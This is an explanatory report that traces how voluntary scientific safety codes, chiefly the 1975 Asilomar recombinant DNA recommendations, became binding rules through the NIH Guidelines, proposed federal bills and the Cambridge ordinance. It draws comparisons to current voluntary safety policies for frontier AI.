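# How scientists' voluntary principles become government rules, from recombinant DNA to frontier AI

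## Voluntary codes, binding rules and the routes between them

Several times, scientists have written safety rules for their own work before any government did. In the best-known case, molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers who work with embryos, synthetic DNA and dangerous viruses later wrote similar codes. In 2017 AI researchers also met at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published pledges and detailed safety policies. Governments have given some of these provisions legal force, weakened others before adopting them, and left others unadopted.

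In this report, a voluntary code is a written set of principles, guidelines or pledges that no law requires anyone to follow. A binding rule is a statute, regulation, ordinance or enforceable condition with a legal or financial penalty for breaking it. Both consist of clauses, which are single provisions that can be traced from one text to the next. Hardening means giving a voluntary clause legal force. Dilution means weakening a clause without deleting it, by requiring less, covering fewer people or removing the check on compliance. Legislators can do both at once by enacting a weakened version of a voluntary clause.

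Lawyers usually call voluntary codes "soft law" and binding rules "hard law". The legal scholar Gary Marchant uses "soft law" for instruments that set real expectations but that no government can directly enforce (Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

### What a breach costs

A guideline is advice. In their summary statement, the scientists at the Asilomar Conference urged colleagues to use its proposals "as a guide", and a biologist who ignored them risked their reputation but faced no formal penalty.

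A funding condition binds whoever accepts the money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the chief American funder of medical research, attaches its guidelines on recombinant DNA to its grants. If a project breaks them, NIH may suspend, limit or end support for that project and for other recombinant DNA research at the same institution (NIH, 2024). It may also require advance approval of the institution's projects. A university that accepts NIH money for one recombinant DNA project must follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA research, including projects funded by companies or charities. A firm whose work involves no NIH money has no obligation to NIH to follow them.

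An ordinance is a law that a city or county passes for its own territory, typically enforced by fines or the loss of a local permit. A statute is a law that a national or state legislature passes, with penalties that can range from fines to prison. A regulation is a detailed rule that an agency makes using power the legislature gave it by statute, and it binds everyone it covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classifies statutes as primary hard law and the agency rules made under them as secondary. It usually counts statements of what an agency "expects" as soft law because they lack the force of law.

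### Five questions to ask of any clause

The label on a document is a poor guide to how much its clauses demand. Five questions do better:

1. Who must act?
2. When must they act?
3. What must they do?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?

These questions are a more detailed version of a scheme that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international relations, put forward with colleagues in 2000. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) explain in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that the scheme places an agreement on three scales: obligation (whether it binds), precision (how exactly it states what to do) and delegation (whether a third party interprets and enforces it). An agreement is soft if it is weak on any one of the three. For example, a formally binding treaty may be worded so vaguely that its parties can do almost anything. The questions "who", "when" and "what" test precision, "who checks"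 tests delegation, and the question about breach tests whether the obligation is backed by any consequences.

The requirement that scientists have risky experiments reviewed beforehand recurs throughout this history. It appeared as a principle in 1975, and NIH made it a condition of funding. *Restricted experiments* (2005), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, also makes it law for a small group of experiments. That regulation was issued under a bioterrorism statute that Congress passed in 2002.

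| | Asilomar Conference | NIH | Code of Federal Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Individual scientists, by request | Any institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA research | Any individual or entity |
| When? | While designing the experiment | Before the molecules enter an organism, cell or virus | Before the experiment, and before keeping anything it produces |
| What must they do? | Match containment to the estimated risk; defer the most dangerous work | Register the experiment and wait for approval | Apply in writing with scientific evidence and wait for approval |
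| Who checks? | Nobody but the investigator | A biosafety committee at the institution; NIH too for some experiments | The US Secretary of Health and Human Services |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing formal | Loss of funds, or advance NIH approval of projects | Loss of approval or of registration; fines under the statute |

In 1975 the Asilomar participants wanted every experiment's design to include containment, meaning physical barriers or weakened organisms that keep an experiment from escaping. They left each investigator to decide alone whether a case needed more containment than they had suggested. Under the NIH version, a committee must approve the experiment before work starts. The investigator files a document that names the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the host organism, any protein the experiment is meant to produce and the containment planned. The committee belongs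 to the institution whose work it reviews, which is an obvious weakness, but outsiders have recently gained a way to monitor it. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a part of its grants policy, institutions must post on a public website the minutes of all committee meetings held since June 2025.

A few experiments need approval from NIH as well as a local committee. The NIH director must approve experiments that would make a microbe resistant to a drug if this could make disease harder to control, and the public must first have at least 15 days to comment. NIH's science policy office must approve the cloning of genes for extremely potent toxins, defined as those that kill half the exposed animals at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight.

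The federal regulation repeats both clauses in nearly the same words, with the same 100-nanogram figure. But it applies to everyone, with or without a grant, and covers only the "select agents" and toxins on the government's list of the most dangerous. The 2002 statute allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation.

The toxin clause also shows why hardening and dilution need separate accounts. At Asilomar, the scientists deferred all cloning of toxin genes because they judged that no existing containment was good enough. The later texts allow researchers to do it with permission. The clause thus gained oversight and a penalty for violations, but its restriction became weaker. Whether that counts as a loss depends on how much containment and knowledge had improved by then. The Asilomar participants had said from the start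 that they expected to revise their risk estimates up or down.

### Five routes to legal force

The NIH case is an example of the quickest route, in which a funder attaches conditions to its money. This needs no new legislation, because an agency that already gives out money can decide what to require in return. Marchant lists private bodies that can apply similar pressure, including journals that refuse papers and insurers that refuse cover, as some did with nanotechnology. None of these conditions binds people who do not need the money, the publication or the insurance.

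Lawmakers can also copy a clause into a statute or regulation, as the American government did with the drug-resistance and toxin clauses. Copying extends the duty to people who never agreed to the code. It also lets everyone with a stake in the wording lobby over it. Changing the clause later takes another round of lawmaking.

A legislature may instead let companies write their own promises and require them to keep the ones they publish. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time), works partly in this way. In 2019, Marchant proposed a version that needs no AI law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it. Because the company writes the promise, it can lower its own legal duty by rewriting it, unless the law also sets a minimum.

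Under a fourth arrangement, the law states a duty in general terms and accepts a detailed code as proof that a company has met it. In the strong form, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity, regulators assume that a company following the code complies, and a company that uses its own methods has to show that they are as good. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* includes voluntary codes only if they have this effect for a legal duty already in force, so it leaves out codes that companies adopt in expectation of a future law.

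The last route is through the courts, and it requires no action by legislators or regulators. Someone who sues over an injury often has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A judge or jury can use a well-known industry standard to decide what was reasonable, even if the standard was voluntary, and Marchant notes that failure to follow one could count as evidence of carelessness. But a standard takes effect this way only after harm has occurred, and only if the victim can trace the harm to the defendant, so this route suits faulty products better than microbes or AI systems whose effects spread widely.

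### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

Scholars disagree about whether a voluntary code makes a law more or less likely. Many treat it as a step towards one. Abbott and Snidal wrote that states sometimes design soft law as "a way station to harder legalization", though they thought it often preferable in its own right. In Shaffer and Pollack's summary, Abbott and Snidal described three pathways: a loose framework treaty acquires precise content, an agreement among a few states gains members, or a non-binding text leads to binding commitments. This work concerns relations between governments, so it applies to laboratories and companies only by analogy.

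Marchant argues that AI changes faster than agencies can write rules and falls under many agencies' jurisdictions, so voluntary codes fill the gap and regulators learn from watching them work. Some codes, he says, then "harden" into regulation. He cites a 2018 California resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles as an early sign of this in AI, but it is weak evidence because the resolution imposed no obligations.

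Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), these policies informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. The paper also cites Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who had argued that voluntary commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation.

The opposing view is that companies regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this works through experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by firms made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The number of companies that sign a code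 may therefore be a poor measure of its success. However, the experiments concerned pollution rather than biology or AI, and reduced support for regulation does not necessarily cause a bill to fail.

A milder charge is that self-regulation delays public rules. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, built a mathematical model of firms, activists who organise boycotts, and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Delay is harder to detect in the historical record than prevention, because nobody can observe when the law would otherwise have come. But *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reviews work in which self-regulation that displaces public rules leaves society better off because it costs less to run, provided that the firms mean what they promise.

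Shaffer and Pollack add that governments and other actors sometimes promote soft law to undermine existing hard law. They expect this most where powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs, and their main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. Hagemann, Skees and Thierer, in *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, see informal governance gradually replacing traditional regulation for many technologies, so in their view the question of what follows soft law may be misplaced.

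The sceptics' specific complaint about frontier AI concerns the fourth of the five questions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI laboratories write their own commitments, decide which risks these cover, choose the tests and revise the commitments alone. Competition then weakens the commitments, because a company that spends less on safety can undercut one that spends more.

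If codes are steps toward law, the record should show their clauses reappearing in recognisable form in binding texts, with clearer duties and an outside checker. Lawmakers should borrow from a code because it worked, and the people who wrote it should mostly accept the law or ask for it. If codes are substitutes for law, they should cluster around moments when lawmakers threaten to legislate, and bills should lose support once a code is in place. Promises should weaken after the threat has passed. Laws should come mainly where outsiders force the matter, after an accident or a local revolt, and the clauses that become law should be those that burden the industry least.

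Under both views the code comes before the law, so the order of events cannot show which is right. A better test is whether the most demanding clauses become law, such as a duty to halt work or to let in an inspector whom the laboratory did not choose. A disclosure rule that companies already follow can become law without anyone giving up much. If the more demanding duties also become law, the case for codes as steps toward binding rules is much stronger. Both views may also be right about a single code, if its easy clauses become law and its demanding ones are quietly dropped.

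## From a scientists' moratorium to the NIH Guidelines, 1973–1976

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist needs a vector, a small piece of DNA that a cell will copy. In the 1970s this was often a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome. The biologist cuts the ring open with an enzyme and cuts DNA from any other organism into fragments with matching ends. The fragments stick to the open ring, another enzyme seals the joins, and the biologist puts the enlarged ring back into a bacterium. Whenever that bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA too. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977) describes this as the typical experiment. Maxine Singer was a biochemist at NIH who contributed to almost every text discussed below.

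The fear arose because the bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*. The laboratory strain, K12, is harmless and rarely settles in the gut, but other strains live there and exchange genes with other bacteria. A laboratory worker might swallow bacteria carrying a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus, and the foreign DNA might pass to bacteria better able to survive and spread. Nobody had seen this happen, and NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reported no known case of a hazardous organism made by the technique. NIH officials also expected most altered bacteria to die out, because foreign genes slow growth. They calculated that a strain that makes up 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival falls to one in a million within 207 generations, or about eight days at one generation an hour. Antibiotic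 resistance was an obvious exception, since it helps a bacterium survive.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In July 1973 about 140 biologists met in New Hampshire for the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, where Stanley Cohen of Stanford University described his latest work. "Here was someone talking about putting any two kinds of DNA together," Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the conference with Dieter Söll, recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. The participants voted to send a public letter to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government. Singer and Söll signed it. They asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines" if these seemed appropriate. They did not ask anyone to stop work, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*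 dates the call for a moratorium to this meeting.

That call came a year later from the Academy's new committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. Its eleven members included Cohen. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Baltimore, Zinder and colleagues, 1974), published that July, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiments: those that would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA able to copy itself. The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee also asked biologists to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria.

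The scientists who called for the moratorium also asked for official rules in the same letter. They asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. NIH established the committee on 7 October 1974, more than four months before the Asilomar Conference.

### What the Asilomar participants agreed

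Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The organisers drafted a provisional statement on the third evening. On the last day, the participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. The organisers then rewrote it to reflect the votes.

The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, contains three main requests.

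- **Match containment to the estimated risk.** The participants set out four levels. At minimal risk, ordinary good practice was enough, such as lab coats and no eating at the bench. Low-risk work also needed restricted access and safety cabinets for procedures that produce a fine spray. Moderate-risk work needed gloves and a laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows in. High-risk work needed airlocks, showers and treatment of waste and exhaust air.
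- **Use weakened organisms.** The participants considered these the most important barrier. They wanted bacteria too fastidious to survive outside the laboratory, and vectors that could grow only in those bacteria. Investigators were to test both rigorously before relying on them.
- **Leave some experiments undone.** With the containment then available, nobody was to clone DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes. Nor was anyone to grow more than 10 litres of a culture able to make a harmful product.

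The statement also made each lead investigator responsible for telling staff about the hazards before work began. It recommended training, periodic health checks and yearly meetings to reassess the risks.

The Asilomar statement had no clause on deliberate misuse, and none on wider ethical questions, although the conference had devoted one of its five subject areas to ethical and legal concerns. The most important omission for the later history was a clause on compliance. Section 5 of the provisional statement dealt with monitoring, but the participants never discussed it, and the organisers dropped it partly because it suited mainly American institutions. Berg and colleagues still thought a proposal for monitoring would be useful, so they outlined one in an appendix to their report to the Academy, where few working biologists would have read it.

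### From statement to Guidelines

NIH's advisory committee met immediately after the conference and had NIH adopt the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules. It then spent the rest of 1975 writing its own guidelines. Many people wrote letters about the July draft, mostly to complain that it was too lax. In December the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. Donald Fredrickson, who had become director of NIH that year, later described this as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

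The committee's chairman telephoned Fredrickson to report that the country had its rules. Fredrickson replied that he wanted a public hearing first, although no law required one, and he held it in February 1976. He recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the changes made afterwards were mainly administrative and that some of the "shoulds" became "shalls". NIH released the Guidelines on 23 June, and they replaced the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976).

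The Guidelines kept four levels of physical containment, now labelled P1 to P4, and specified the equipment and procedures for each. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches. P4 was a separate building or a sealed area within a building, of the kind built for the most dangerous natural microbes.

A second scale, EK1 to EK3, graded how weak the organisms were. EK1 was the standard K12 strain with suitable vectors. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacterium or the vector genetically until the inserted DNA had no more than one chance in 100 million of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 systems had to meet the same limit, confirmed by tests in animals, including humans or other primates. A system qualified as EK2 or EK3 only after NIH had certified it. Every permitted experiment had to meet a minimum level on both scales, so that one barrier would remain if the other failed.

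Singer lists six kinds of experiment that the Guidelines banned:

1. using DNA from highly dangerous microbes or from tumour viruses of moderate risk;
2. deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
3. making a plant disease more severe or able to infect more species;
4. deliberately releasing any organism that contains recombinant DNA;
5. giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could undermine a treatment;
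6. growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the advisory committee grants an exception.

Each institution also had to set up a "biohazards committee", the forerunner of today's biosafety committees, to certify to NIH every year that the laboratory's facilities, procedures and training were adequate. The advisory committee had wanted to keep local committees from deciding how much containment an experiment needed, and the draft said this was not their job. Fredrickson deleted that sentence, so institutions could give their committees the job but did not have to. The Guidelines also recommended that committees keep minutes open to public inspection.

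### Clause by clause

| Subject | Asilomar statement, 1975 | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical containment | Four levels, briefly described | Four levels, specified in detail | Copied and made precise |
| Weakened organisms | Investigator tests them | Numerical limit; NIH certifies them | Tightened |
| Highly dangerous microbes | Deferred | Banned, along with cells infected by them and some tumour viruses | Tightened |
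| Drug resistance in disease-causing microbes | Allowed with moderate- or high-risk containment | Banned if new to the microbe and a threat to treatment | Tightened |
| Toxin genes | Deferred | Ban covers only very potent toxins | Loosened |
| Harmful cultures over 10 litres | Deferred | Banned, with exceptions by permission | Loosened |
| Worse plant diseases | No specific clause | Banned | Added |
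| Release into the environment | No clause | Banned | Added |
| Local committee | No clause | Required | Added |
| Accidents and serious illness | Emergency training and health checks | Written report to NIH and the local committee | Reporting added |
| Breach | No penalty | Loss of funding | Added |

NIH described the Asilomar rules as "considerably less stringent" than its own and said that it had expanded the list of deferred experiments. Both statements are broadly right, but of the three kinds of experiment that the Asilomar participants deferred, NIH widened the restriction on one and relaxed it on the other two. Because the toxin ban covered only work done "deliberately," a biologist could still clone random fragments of a venomous snake's DNA in a P3 laboratory with an EK2 host. NIH also held that the drug-resistance ban did not apply to *E. coli*, the organism that most laboratories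 were using, because it already acquires resistance to every antibiotic known to act against it.

NIH chose an example that overstates the difference between the Asilomar statement and the Guidelines. It concerned a plasmid carrying the part of SV40, a monkey virus, that does not cause cancer. According to NIH, the Asilomar statement allowed this with minimal containment, while the Guidelines required P3 or P4. The statement actually assigns such fragments to moderate-risk containment, which is close to P3. The Guidelines were still stricter, because they required a weakened host and, until tests had shown the cloned DNA to be harmless, either a P4 laboratory or an EK3 host.

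The ban on release was largely Fredrickson's decision. The committee's draft would have allowed release after a series of controlled tests had left no reasonable doubt of safety. One member, Roy Curtiss, asked for more specific tests and some form of review. Fredrickson instead banned release outright because he thought it unlikely that anyone would soon make an organism that everyone accepted as beneficial. He expected to change the clause once agriculture had a real use for such an organism.

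Like the Asilomar recommendations, the NIH Guidelines had no clause on misuse or ethics, though officials discussed both in the environmental statement. They called discussion of sabotage hypothetical. On biological warfare, they relied on a July 1975 letter from the government's arms control agency to David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers. The agency's lawyer advised that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, already covered those made with recombinant DNA. The officials wrote that questions about changing human heredity needed broad public discussion, and that the Guidelines dealt with safety. The government's first rules kept the scientists' definition of the problem as accidental escape.

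### Monkey DNA under both texts

Suppose that in 1976 a biologist wanted to run a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all the DNA of an adult monkey and cloning the fragments in *E. coli*. Both texts treated such experiments as among the riskier kinds, because nobody would know in advance which genes the fragments contained. Monkey DNA might carry a hidden virus able to infect people, or genes for proteins that act in the human body.

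Under the Asilomar statement, the biologist needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector shown to have limited ability to grow outside it. The biologist judged whether the experiment met that standard, and no one else had to approve it before it began.

Under the Guidelines, the same experiment needed either P3 with an EK3 host or P4 with an EK2 host. No EK3 host existed, which, as Singer pointed out, left only the P4 option, and there were few P4 laboratories. Fredrickson acknowledged that requiring EK3 amounted to a moratorium on the experiments that depended on it. A biologist who used embryonic tissue, which is less likely to carry viruses, could work at P3 with an EK2 host.

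The biologist also had to include a hazard estimate and the local committee's certificate in the grant application. The scientists who reviewed the application for NIH assessed the containment themselves, and NIH staff could not award the money until the proposal conformed to the guidelines.

The difference narrowed once the biologist had isolated a single fragment and shown it to be harmless. The Asilomar participants would have allowed work on it under moderate-risk containment with existing vectors, or low-risk containment once safer vectors became available. The Guidelines allowed P2 and EK1, which is roughly low-risk containment with an ordinary laboratory strain. At this stage NIH asked for no more containment than the scientists had, and arguably for less. But it added a check by requiring the biologist to send it the evidence and wait for permission.

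### Binding without a law

NIH needed no new statute to enforce the Guidelines because it made compliance a condition of its grants. It warned that non-compliance would end a project's funding. Scientists with existing grants had to confirm that they complied and stop any work that did not, although they could ask to keep using clones made under the Asilomar rules. The threat was serious because NIH paid for so much American biomedical research. It sent the Guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors.

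According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the original NIH Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. NIH's rules now also cover an institution's privately funded projects, but the original version did not. A government paper, *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, stated that the Guidelines had no legal effect on private research. NIH tried to extend them by persuasion. By January 1977, four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had applied them to their own grantees. NIH also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment, and it met with drug companies, hoping they would comply voluntarily.

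*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) judges the first Guidelines a success for self-regulation. That term fairly describes who wrote them, since all but one of the advisory committee's fourteen members in July 1976 were scientists, but it fits their enforcement less well. Fredrickson wrote that by spring 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". He also feared that communities would regulate or prohibit the research themselves if federal standards did not come quickly. In his account, the scientists had asked for official guidelines in 1974, and NIH used them partly to head off stricter rules from elsewhere.

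The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to NIH regulating recombinant DNA research at all. According to the National Library of Medicine, he saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest because the agency also funded most of that research. An agency that wants its projects to succeed has a reason to set lenient rules and overlook breaches. He also considered NIH regulation an encroachment on scientific freedom, an objection that would apply whether the agency was strict or lenient.

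Fredrickson argued that NIH could revise guidelines faster than Congress could amend a law. Knowledge of the hazards was changing quickly, and he expected the containment levels to change with it. He also thought that scientists would accept guidelines more readily than a law. This is a good argument against writing P-levels into a statute, but it does not address Chargaff's objection. Someone other than the funder could have enforced flexible rules, and NIH's own list of alternatives included asking the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration to do it. Fredrickson's open hearings and published records were a partial answer because they let outsiders see how NIH used its power, but NIH still made the decision.

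At first, NIH did not revise the Guidelines as quickly as promised. They were supposed to be reviewed at least once a year, and Fredrickson later judged that they needed revision within six months. Yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years, until NIH relaxed them in January 1979. He partly blamed NIH for issuing them without a procedure for changing them or the discretion to make minor adjustments. Opponents of the research could therefore contest how NIH made each change as well as the change itself. He still defended the decision not to copy regulatory agencies' formal procedures, which he believed would have made timely revision even harder.

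## Failed federal bills, local ordinances and the relaxing of the NIH Guidelines, 1976 to today

By early 1977 the Guidelines bound most scientists who received federal money, but a drug company that paid for its own research could ignore them. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy had asked President Ford in July 1976 to explore every way of making all laboratories comply. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which reported in March 1977 that existing statutes did not cover all recombinant DNA research.

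Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) explains the gaps in existing law. The workplace safety law dealt with "recognized hazards", and nobody had shown that recombinant DNA was one. The Toxic Substances Control Act exempted chemicals made for scientific experiments. A public health law on communicable disease could cover the laboratories only if officials concluded that the laboratories' products might cause human disease, which was in dispute. The committee recommended a new law.

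### What the bills would have required

Fredrickson counts 12 bills introduced in Congress in 1977 and 1978, while Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, counts 16 in 1977 alone. The proposals ranged from a total moratorium to licences for laboratories, according to Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. The safety standards caused little argument. Zimmerman (1978), a House staff member, writes in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that everyone expected them to be NIH's. Congress fought over who would enforce them, how harshly, and whether cities could add their own.

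An early bill from Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger would have made researchers liable for any injury their work caused, even if they had been careful. It would also have denied patents to anyone who broke the Guidelines or withheld details of the research.

S. 1217, the main Senate bill, was milder when Kennedy introduced it for the Carter administration in April 1977. It would have required the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, to issue the Guidelines as interim regulations, license laboratories and inspect them. Kennedy then rewrote it to give these powers to an independent commission of 11 members, including six who had never worked in biological research. The Senate committee argued that HEW should not regulate research that NIH paid for, which was also Chargaff's objection.

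Scientific societies fought the new version. Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, quotes Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, on the "amazing coalition" of more than two dozen groups that agreed on principles for a law. The groups considered the commission a needless bureaucracy and thought the bill gave laypeople too much control over local committees. Sullivan, in *Legislating the Laboratories*, reports that 277 participants at two scientific conferences signed protests that summer. The coalition still found a rival House bill mostly acceptable, and it wanted HEW to keep the authority and be free to change the standards.

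Many researchers wanted a federal law mainly because its preemption clause would displace local rules. The original S. 1217 would have done this but required HEW to exempt any local rule at least as strict as the federal one. H.R. 11192, a House bill of February 1978, would also have required a city to show that its stricter rule was necessary to protect health or the environment. University administrations lobbied for strong preemption and environmental groups against it. When a House committee approved the clause, opponents complained that the chairman had ignored a request for a roll call. *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that an aide to one of those opponents conceded that the chairman had enough votes anyway.

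In other respects H.R. 11192 was modest. For two years it would have applied the Guidelines' containment rules to everyone and let HEW inspect laboratories. Violators could lose HEW grants, pay a $5,000 civil fine or face a court injunction. Fredrickson endorsed the bill. S. 1217 and H.R. 11192 cleared committee, but neither reached the floor.

### Why Congress passed no law

Zimmerman blamed the stalled legislation on scientists who misunderstood administrative law and on the many amendments about procedure. The drafters of H.R. 11192 tried to avoid both problems, but it stalled too. Fredrickson gave more weight to the scientists' appeals, after which legislators' "ardor" for regulation cooled. The scientists also had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where about 50 specialists agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn *E. coli* K12 into an epidemic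 pathogen.

Congress did not pass a law even after a breach of the Guidelines. In November 1977 senators questioned Fredrickson and two California biologists about a university laboratory that had cloned the insulin gene in a vector NIH had not yet certified. NIH had learned of the breach from a journalist.

*Innovation in biosafety oversight* attributes the bills' failure partly to the success of the Guidelines, which made a law seem less urgent. By 1982 most companies had decided to comply voluntarily. This fits the view of codes as substitutes for law. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a much smaller bill, S. 2234, which would only have required people outside the Guidelines to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on that either, which suggests that even an undemanding bill can fail if legislators no longer see a problem for it to solve.

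### The Cambridge ordinance

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had meanwhile made the Guidelines law. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory there. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that in February 1976 Harvard announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section, describing the project as a renovation without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June a local weekly ran a cover story. The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long sought confrontations with Harvard.

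Sources disagree about when the city council held its hearings and how long its moratorium was. The National Library of Medicine dates the hearings to the summer of 1977, but the council had already passed its ordinance by then. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by activists who wanted a national moratorium, gives the dates as 23 June and 7 July 1976. At the second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Talbot and others give the length as six months, which is roughly the time that passed before the city's review board reported.

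The board consisted of residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, but no research biologists. They heard 75 hours of testimony and, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. On 7 February 1977 the council passed the ordinance 9–0. Vellucci, who had proposed a complete ban, voted for the ordinance.

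The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. It also added clauses of its own:

- Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.
- Each institution's committee needed at least one outside member, whom the city's health policy board was to approve.
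- P3 experiments had to use a host weakened to at least EK2.
- Institutions had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, and to check as far as possible whether any survived in workers' intestines.
- Institutions had to investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city.
- A new city committee was to review every proposal and visit laboratories.
- Nobody could do experiments that required more than P3 with EK2.
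- If NIH lowered the containment for an experiment, the city committee had to approve the change.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the facility.

The shotgun experiment with adult monkey DNA was therefore illegal in Cambridge, although NIH allowed it at P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) complained to its provost that the city forbade research that was "legal by NIH" standards.

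The council inadvertently repealed the ordinance in 1978, and by 1979 the city committee had too few members to function. In 1980 a company, Biogen, wanted a laboratory near Harvard and MIT. It had the ordinance revived, preferring a city that had already settled its rules to one that had yet to debate them. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it resisted annual permit reviews, because the city could then have stopped its work after it had spent millions. The revised ordinance, which the council passed in April 1981, required an annual inspection instead and set a separate procedure for large-scale work. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of altered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from nearby sewers.

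The later version of Cambridge's ordinance, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), requires a permit for any use of recombinant DNA and sets a fine of $300 a day. It keeps the ban on work at the highest containment level. A permit holder must report an accidental release within 24 hours if it could be a significant hazard. The city has less control over NIH's changes to its guidelines than it did in 1977, because those changes now take effect unless the health commissioner acts within 60 days.

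Talbot reports that by 1983 Princeton, Amherst, Waltham, Berkeley, Emeryville, New York State and Maryland had also made the Guidelines mandatory. All these places shared that clause with Cambridge, and it was the one that mattered for companies. In Boston, residents near the hospitals wanted the city to monitor laboratories' sewers, but after researchers lobbied against this, the city settled on rules close to Cambridge's 1981 ordinance. Scheffler counts 90 communities around Boston with such rules by 2024. These laws did not always change much. Cetus, a Californian company, stayed in Emeryville after the city regulated it, hoping for lax enforcement.

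The ordinances support both views of how codes become law. Cambridge acted because outsiders forced it to, as the sceptics would expect. But the council adopted nearly all of the scientists' containment rules and made some stricter, and a company later asked for the resulting rules.

### Relaxing the Guidelines, 1978–1982

NIH's advisory committee began revising the Guidelines in January 1977. The version NIH issued in December 1978 lowered containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that it also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In return, NIH opened its procedures to outsiders. The advisory committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Local committees had to include two people unconnected with the institution. NIH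 also set out a procedure for future changes, with public notice 30 days before the committee met and a vote in open session.

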